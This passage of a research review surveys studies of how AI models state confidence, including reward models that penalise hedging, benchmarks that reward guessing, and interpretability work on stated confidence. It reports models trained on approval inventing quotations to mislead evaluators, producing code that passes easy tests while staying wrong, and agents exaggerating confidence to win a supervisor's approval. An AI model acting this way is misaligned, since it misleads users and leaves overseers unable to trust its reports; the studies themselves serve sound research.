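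People can also rate a correct answer lower when it is hedged. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues studied, ratings of correct placements fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100 when the AI's message wrongly expressed doubt, although only 13 turns had such a message.

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like emphasis. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four collections of paired answers that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. But emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, and plain statements did better than either. The differences are small and may partly reflect answer quality, since a writer who hedges may also know less.

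Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model on questions about capital cities, giving it only the opening phrase of each reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. These scores rank the three styles in the same order as the preference data, even though the openings did not differ in content.

A model that learns to drop its hedges will sound confident even if it never uses an emphatic phrase. When Zhou and colleagues showed participants only the start of an AI's answer, participants chose to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

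### Confidence scores that sway reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether a reward model would pay for a confidence score that had nothing to do with the answer:

1. They took about 3,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test collection that labels one answer in each pair as the better one.
2. They added an instruction to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10.
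3. They attached the scores themselves, drawing high ones at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3.
4. They recorded which version each reward model preferred.

Two of the models below are ordinary reward models. The third, Tulu-2-DPO, is a chat model that can also be used as one, because DPO treats how much training has raised an answer's probability as the reward for that answer.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3 reward model | Tulu-2-DPO |
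|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer, no scores attached | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Picks the high score when both versions contain the better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Picks the high score when both versions contain the worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Picks the better answer when it has a low score and the worse one has a high score | 41% | 48% | 64% |

Adding a random confidence score to the end of the text reversed ArmoRM's preference in most pairs. The test is somewhat artificial, because reward models are rarely trained on confidence scores and have had little chance to learn what a 2 out of 10 should mean. But the same gap in their training exists when developers use them to train a model that states its confidence.

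Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that chat models stated before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions about common sense. The models' stated confidence was spread over much of the scale before training, but mostly near the top after training with DPO or the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

They conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They tested two models on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13. Higher confidence harms calibration less when accuracy also rises. On the common-sense questions, for example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy without reasoning rose from 71.8% to 76.4%, and its ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173.

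Their experiments show the reward model's influence more clearly in one variant of PPO, where some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the biased reward model could reward high scores directly. When the resulting Llama-3-8B answered without reasoning, its accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.99 and 1.00 on all six sets. A model that always gives full confidence has an ECE of exactly one minus its accuracy, so this one must have given 10 out of 10 almost every time. Its AUROC was close to 0.5, as expected when the score almost never changes. The effect on Mistral-7B was milder.

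### Two corrected training methods

One of Leng and colleagues' remedies, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. For a better answer c and a worse answer w, each with a high or a low confidence score attached, it adds the penalty

−log σ( R(c, high) − R(c, low) ) − log σ( R(w, low) − R(w, high) )

where R is the reward and σ is the same function as in ordinary reward-model training. The penalty falls when the reward model prefers high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. After retraining, the Llama-3 reward model picked the high score for 64% of the better answers and 38% of the worse ones, compared with 97% and 94% before. It was about as good as before at picking the better answer when no scores were attached.

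The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence score from the text, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average A of recent rewards. With the stated confidence s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for training becomes

r + 2 × (r − A) × (s − 0.5)

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 if it scores 1 point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

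PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C had a lower ECE in all 24. Accuracy and chat benchmark scores were similar. However, the corrected models' confidence was still a poor guide to which of their answers were right. On the common-sense questions, PPO-C cut Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, but its AUROC stayed at 0.58. Neither method reached an AUROC of 0.70 on any set. On school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning, where the models got only about a tenth of the answers right, ECE remained near 0.8.

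One possible reason is that PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model that expects to score even slightly above average gets the highest reward by claiming full confidence. The absolute-distance score has the same fault. Both methods also depend on which answers the reward model scores highly or the preference data marks as preferred, and those answers are not always true.

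The same extra penalty can be added to DPO. A Mistral-7B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.10 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.29 for the DPO model it started from. More than a third of that reduction came from the additional preference data, since further DPO on the same data without confidence scores lowered ECE to 0.21.

### The bias in newer reward models

More recent reward models still penalise hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including the top model in a public ranking, along with the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Ideally, a reward model that can answer the question would rank a plain right answer first,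 then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

All five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Hedging makes an answer longer, and several of the newer models penalise length. But the OpenAssistant model scores long answers higher and still scored hedged ones lower, so length can't be the whole explanation.

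Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple correction. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer before the model computed its reward:

h − (p · h) p

After the correction, the bias shrank in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. Each model now scored plain wording higher on questions where it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged wording higher where it could not. So the reward models contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias against hedging had masked.

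A similar correction for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high" was less dependable. At the same strength, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with the corrected rewards, so their results don't show whether the models' wording would improve. Such training may also have side effects, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

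Automated graders don't penalise all cautious language. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models prefer vague statements more than people do. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a large set of ratings that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, gave to answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Many of these hedges were forms of "suggest", which can mark an inference from what a picture shows. Fein and colleagues' experiment found a penalty for openly admitting doubt about the answer. That difference may explain part of the conflict between the results, and GPT-4V may also have different preferences.

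### Approval without accuracy

Training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing in ways that have little to do with hedging. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. For this model, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes to check each one.

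For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on two kinds of human judgement. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
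| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators also spent as much time, or slightly more, on the later answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

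The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that people found persuasive, and it defended wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. Readers can therefore become more confident in an answer because it appears better supported, even if its tone stays the same.

The experiment has limits. It used models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. The reading model had first learned to imitate arguments from a study of debate, so it was trained to persuade from the start. The programming reward was a proxy for human approval, although it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Wen and colleagues note that evaluators with more skill or time might be harder to mislead.

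### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Of the ten well-known benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10 but may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

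Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards typically uses the same scoring, giving 0 to both a failed attempt and a refusal to answer. Public benchmarks would influence training less directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much it changes a model's behaviour.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

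Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. The test sets a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points and the average score is 4p − 3. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. (The 2025 version of the argument misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

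The 2026 version tests the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. The prompts described an equivalent scheme with partial credit for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only if a model was more than 75% likely to be right, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right.

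Stating the penalty also changed which methods looked useful. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer following the benchmark would have rejected it. With stated penalties of 1, 3 and 9, the method improved the scores of all four models.

### From guessing to sounding sure

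The scoring argument explains why a model answers when it could abstain, but not why the answer sounds certain. On a question about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure" should earn the same point, so ordinary scoring gives a model no reason to drop the hedge. The penalty rule doesn't either, because above the threshold it gives cautious and emphatic answers the same score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) analyse only the decision about what to state and leave the finer ways of signalling doubt to other work.

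A dislike of hedging among graders would explain why models state guesses without expressing doubt. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but takes off 0.1 for any expression of doubt. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, "I don't know" earns at most 0, a hedged guess earns 0.3 on average and a plain guess earns 0.4. Even this small penalty makes the plain guess the best choice. A grader that treats hedged answers as refusals would have the same effect, and so could fine-tuning on examples that never hedge.

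*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) finds the pattern we would expect if graders and reward models favoured confident answers. The models it tested hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic, so most of the false confidence came from plain statements. Hedging was more common in wrong answers, but it is a weak guide to whether an answer is wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56 (0.5 is chance). The tests used finished models, so they can't show how much of the pattern is due to scoring, raters' tastes or the style of the training examples.

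The same tests included questions that left out a detail needed to answer them, such as which of several people or things they were about. When the models answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and only 27 of their 471 answers noted the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

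## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the model produces a number or phrase from whatever information its network contains about the answer. Researchers study how it does this by changing activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and recording how the stated confidence changes. Their experiments suggest that models have some usable information about how likely they are to be right, but that the confidence they state leaves much of it out.

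### When the rating forms

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it could form a rating as it answers and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities, mostly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it a trivia question, its own answer and then a request for a confidence rating, and focused on the model's activations at the line break directly after the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these activations cannot depend on the request that follows. If changing them changes the rating, they already contained information relevant to the rating before the request.

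When the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a question where the model gave a low rating into one where it gave a high rating, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. They also cut connections inside the network. Stopping the position that produces the rating from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Stopping it from drawing on the question and the answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to produce its rating mainly by retrieving information from the line break, but the effects were partial, so it may use other routes too.

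The stored rating reflects more than the probability of the answer. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained at least 38%. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

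### The components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a network that push stated confidence up after a wrong answer. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The search had four steps:

1. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a copy of the conversation with the correct answer in its place.
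2. In both versions, they measured the model's preference for high ratings: the average score it gave to six numbers from 70 to 99, minus the average for six numbers from 0 to 30.
3. They kept the cases where this preference fell sharply after the swap.
4. For each connection between components, they multiplied the change in its signal between the two versions by the sensitivity of the preference to that signal. A large product marks a connection that does much to raise the rating.

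The most influential components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across all three question sets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%.

Zhao and colleagues then altered only the ten most influential components while the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 when they subtracted part of the signal that raises confidence. Llama's fell from 0.570 to 0.018 when they replaced the components' output with an average.

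The Brier scores are less impressive. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen was right 62.5% of the time, and its best Brier score after the changes was 0.263. It would have done better by stating 62.5% for every answer, which scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. On a set of Google search questions, it was right about a fifth of the time, and its best score was 0.159, roughly what it would have scored by stating that accuracy for every answer. The ten components seem to control how high the ratings are overall, but altering them did little to help the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

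Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one also changes the answer's meaning and wording, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with other replacements. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high ratings | Top ten components shared with the original search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
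| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The model's confidence fell about as much for another wrong profession as for the correct one. The high rating depended on whether the model had committed to the answer, and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct.

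This control covers one model and one question set, and only cases chosen because the correct answer had lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and when the search was run on those, none of the top ten components were on the original list. So the control shows that one group of components can keep stated confidence high whether or not the answer is correct, but not that stated confidence is unrelated to correctness in general.

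### Confidence in its own answers

Zhao and colleagues put all their replacements in the model's own turn of the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) kept the answer the same and varied whose turn it appeared in. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the option was correct. An answer in the model's turn could therefore be one the model would never have chosen.

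The models were more confident in answers that appeared in their own turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a seven-step verbal scale. We would expect the reverse from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

Presenting the answer as the user's lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for the verbal scale. The paper calls this an improvement of up to 26%, meaning 26 percentage points rather than a 26% reduction in ECE. The effect varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, ECE fell by 0.44 for Qwen3-30B but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-70B.

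Some of the improvement follows from the design. Each model rated all four options and only one was correct, so the average accuracy was 25% and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The ratings for the four options should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 198% and 315% in the model's turn, depending on the type of rating, and still averaged between 135% and 243% in the user's turn. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

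However, the effect also appeared on open questions, including school mathematics, where moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by averages of 0.06 to 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with an effect of 0.08 to 0.11 on MMLU. The bias therefore seems real, but 26 points is near the top of the range.

The experiments also help separate the effects of the chat format and post-training. Without the format, post-training raised the ECE of the models' answer probabilities by an average of 0.13, and adding the format raised it by another 0.03. The format had a far larger effect in Huang and colleagues' tests of confident errors.

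### Acting on confidence

Stated confidence could be a poor guide to correctness because the model has no better internal signal to report. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal confidence in models' behavior instead of their statements. The researchers turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first had to pick an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. They rescaled these probabilities to match accuracy on separate questions, then gave the models the original questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

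GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The confidence recorded in the first round was the best predictor of which ones, with a standardised effect of 0.99, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of declining by about 63%. This effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant text. But declining more than half the questions raised the model's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

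To test whether Gemma's confidence affects its decision to answer a question, the researchers changed its activations while it was deciding. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions when its activations were left alone. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest change towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest change towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence accounted for 26%.

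This is weaker evidence than the size of the swing suggests. The researchers found the direction to push by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than declining with questions where the gap was small, so pushing along it should, almost by construction, change how often the model declines. The experiment shows that Gemma has an internal preference for answering that researchers can adjust, but this preference may not be an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The first two rounds are better evidence on that point, because the researchers measured confidence before Gemma had the option to decline.

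In a final test, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its own confidence affected its decision about as much as the threshold did. But it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it declined about half the time even when the threshold was only 46%. The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often.

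Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence after the first round. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, and correlated with them at only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet in all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. The ratings therefore contain some information about the model's behavior that answer probabilities don't.

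### Whether the wording follows

If a model's internal confidence can guide its decision to answer, it might also guide its choice of words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this leniently, requiring only that a model use a word like "perhaps" consistently, even if a person would mean something different by it. For 13 models and 11 question sets, the researchers averaged the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers, over all the sentences containing a given phrase. They then used the average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

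For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average when the new sentences came from the same question set, but by 0.26 when they came from a different one. A reader who had worked out what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers on one subject could be badly wrong about what it meant on another. Qwen3-32B was much more consistent, with errors of 0.11 and 0.13.

The averages tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, which suggests another interpretation. Suppose a model says "I think" whenever its confidence is between 50% and 90%. The phrase's average will be close to 90% on easy questions and close to 50% on hard ones, even though the model uses the same rule for both. The shift between question sets doesn't prove that the meaning of the phrase has changed. Either way, a reader learns little from a phrase that covers such a wide range.

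Models that reason at length give readers much more wording to interpret. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step of the reasoning for assertiveness D and internal confidence C, both from 0 to 1, and defined its faithfulness as

F = 1 − |D − C|

One study compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. On graduate-level science questions, fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's assertiveness from 0.96 to 0.58. Its internal confidence, estimated from its activations and token probabilities, barely changed (0.91 before and 0.93 after), so its overall faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The fine-tuned model's responses contained more hesitation and self-questioning, most likely because it had learned the style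 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning along with the content.

Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen3-8B trained in a similar way scored 0.79 on very hard expert questions, while the standard Qwen3-8B, also a reasoning model, scored 0.55. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was more assertive and had lower token-based confidence, which brought the two measures closer together.

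Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on resampling each step. The token measure has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divided it by 8 and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would have changed the gaps between D and C. Their comparisons are more informative when the measures agree. For example, asking the models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference on any of the three measures.

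### What each step loses

A model can only report information that its network contains, and sometimes there is little. In the experiment on declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probe separated questions Gemma would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 for answer probability. On those questions, better reporting of what the probe found would have helped readers very little.

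Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used a probe to estimate Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from its activations before it answered. The estimate had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of repeated attempts that the model got right. But the direction in the network that tracked accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that tracked stated confidence, so the two could vary almost independently.

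Miao and Ungar then adjusted the network so that the model stated roughly the probability the probe had estimated. On mathematics problems, this cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. But the probe had learned from records of which answers were correct, so the result shows only that the network contained the information, not that the model could have used it unaided.

When a model turns its internal signal into a stated confidence, it can preserve the ranking of answers but distort the scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. Both ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC of about 0.76), but the stated probabilities had about twice the calibration error (ECE of 0.093, versus 0.044 for the probe). Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance were right 70% of the time. A table of past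 results can correct this kind of distortion fairly easily by converting 93% into 70%.

Stated confidence sometimes also ranks answers poorly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examines calculations that continue from a corrupted step. The models' activations clearly showed the corruption, but their stated confidence mainly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

Expressing confidence in words loses still more information. In the study of uncertainty markers, most models ranked phrases in a similar order from one question set to another when the researchers counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase of its own. When they left it out, the average correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most other models also showed a marked drop. A reader can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedges, but much less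 from whether it chooses "probably", "perhaps" or "I think".

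## When optimisation inflates confidence in formal models

A proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score when it reports its honest probability. The best report can change if confidence also brings another benefit, such as permission to act. For example, a supervisor might let a coding agent proceed with a change only if the agent reports a high enough probability that the change will work.

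Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, turn this conflict into a decision problem. An agent chooses an action with a true chance of success p and reports a confidence r. The supervisor approves with probability q(r), and an approved action earns a task reward R between 0 and 1. If the Brier score measures accuracy, the agent's average payoff, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the report, is

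−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

where w_C is the weight on accurate confidence and w_A the weight on winning approval.

### Approval that rises in a straight line

In the simplest case, the chance of approval equals the reported confidence, so q(r) = r, and the task reward is 1. A group of supervisors would produce this rule if each had a personal cut-off and the cut-offs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The payoff is then −w_C (r − p)² + w_A r, and its slope is

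−2 w_C (r − p) + w_A

The payoff is highest where the slope is zero, at r = p + w_A / (2w_C).

With p = 0.6, w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.3, the best report is 0.75. On this scale, an honest report of 0.6 scores 0.18, while a report of 0.75 scores 0.225 − 0.0225 = 0.2025. Reducing w_A shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it. Close to the truth, the accuracy penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, whereas the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration always raises the score.

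The agent reports p + 0.15 for weak and strong claims alike, except that it reports 1 when p is above 0.85. Claims below 0.85 stay in the same order, so their AUROC is unchanged. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that a reader who knows the weights can undo the shift by subtracting a constant.

The uniform increase also depends on using the Brier score. Under the log score, it follows from the general formula in the trilemma paper that the exaggeration is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) when the approval weight is small, so claims near 50% rise most even though approval is still linear. With the same weights as before, the best report rises from 10% to 13.5%, from 50% to 57% and from 90% to 92%.

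### Approval above a threshold

Now suppose the supervisor approves only reports of 0.8 or more, and everything else in the Brier example stays the same. If a claim's true chance is below 0.8, a report between that chance and 0.8 loses accuracy without gaining approval, and a report above 0.8 is even less accurate with no further benefit. The agent therefore reports either the true chance or exactly 0.8.

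For a claim with p = 0.6, reporting 0.8 brings a penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and a gain of 0.3, so the agent exaggerates. For a claim with p = 0.2, the penalty of 0.36 exceeds the gain, so the agent reports 0.2. The penalty equals the gain at p = 0.8 − √0.3, or about 0.25.

| True chance of success | Best report, straight-line approval | Best report, threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
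| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The approval rule therefore determines what the theory predicts about weak and strong claims. A linear rule raises them by the same amount until they reach the ceiling. A threshold rule raises only the claims in the middle, and exaggerates most just above the lower cut-off. Under the threshold rule, a reader who sees 0.8 can't tell whether the true chance was 0.3 or 0.6, and adjusting the number can't recover the difference.

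Whether the agent inflates its confidence also depends on how much approval is worth. If w_A were above 0.64, the agent would report 0.8 even for a claim with no chance of success. If the task reward were 0.1 instead of 1, approval would be worth only 0.03, and the agent would honestly report 0.6 for the claim with p = 0.6.

### Why a supervisor might prefer a threshold

A supervisor who expects exaggeration can compensate by raising the threshold for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma give an example in which actions are worth approving if their chance of success is at least 0.4, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent when w_C = 1. They set the threshold at 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7. An agent whose true chance is 0.4 is indifferent between reporting it honestly and claiming 0.7, and an agent with a lower chance does better by being honest. The supervisor therefore approves exactly the right actions, even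 though agents report every chance between 0.4 and 0.7 as 0.7.

No straight-line rule can sort the actions this well, because it gives nearly the same approval to an action just below 0.4 as to one just above. A rule without a jump can, if it rises steeply enough to full approval at 0.7. But if approval is worth more than (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, some agents below 0.4 will exaggerate all the way to 1, and no threshold can exclude them.

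In this model, miscalibration doesn't harm the supervisor, but it does harm anyone else who reads the 0.7 as a probability. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier with identifying the underlying conflict in earlier work on experts who have a stake in the decisions they advise on. Their own result is that a supervisor who chooses the best approval rule creates that conflict.

### The trilemma

The trilemma concerns three goals: choosing the most useful action, reporting its true chance of success, and always having permission to proceed. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't fully achieve all three if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold. An agent that chooses such an action and reports its chance honestly has to wait for permission. It could instead get approval by exaggerating the chance, or by switching to a safer and less useful action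 if one is available.

The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. The payoff formula is more informative because it predicts when exaggeration is worthwhile.

They suggest two solutions. An agent can hand the blocked tasks to a competent person or system, if something enforces honest reporting. Alternatively, a separate model can report the confidence and receive a reward only for accuracy. This sets w_A to zero for the reporting model, but that model must know as much about the chance of success as the agent that acts.

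Checking outcomes can expose exaggerated confidence, but detecting small exaggerations takes a lot of data. By the paper's bound, about 150 outcomes from similar claims are enough to detect a shift in stated confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. For a shift of 0.05, the figure is about 2,400.

### Whether training reaches the best report

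The formulas identify the report with the highest reward, but training may not find it. In the threshold example, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.01. A learning process that takes only small steps towards higher reward can stay at the honest report because it never tries 0.8. When approval rises smoothly, even a small step upwards increases the reward.

Lovén and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, pushes reports upwards from the truth under the Brier score. The proof assumes that reports vary symmetrically around their average and have no upper or lower limit. But probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers give a counterexample with reports confined to that range. In this case, training at first pushes confidence below the truth unless w_A is more than about 7.6 times w_C.

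A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also limit the exaggeration. If that model is well calibrated and stays fixed, a strong penalty keeps the trained model near it. But if developers replace the starting model with the newly trained one after each round, the limit moves too, and exaggeration can build up.

### The best-of-N experiment

The experiment by Lovén and colleagues used selection instead of training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same task and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, and the 100 tasks covered arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. The program checked each answer and gave it the score

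−w_C × (r − y)² + w_A if r is at or above the threshold

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Below the threshold, the answer received only the first term. The researchers varied N from 1 to 32, the ratio w_A / w_C from 0 to 4 and the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. With five random seeds, this made 540 configurations.

The confidence r was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The researchers had first tried stated confidence, but it was 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, which left almost no variation to select on. The results therefore concern answer probability, averaged in a way that depends on length and wording.

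With no bonus for approval, picking the best of 32 answers cut the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27, an effect of 1.31 standard deviations. Raising the approval bonus (w_A / w_C) from 0 to 4 made the Brier score worse by 0.113, or 41%, an effect of 1.10 standard deviations. The bonus thus cancelled about two-fifths of the benefit of selection, but the selected answers still scored better than single unselected ones.

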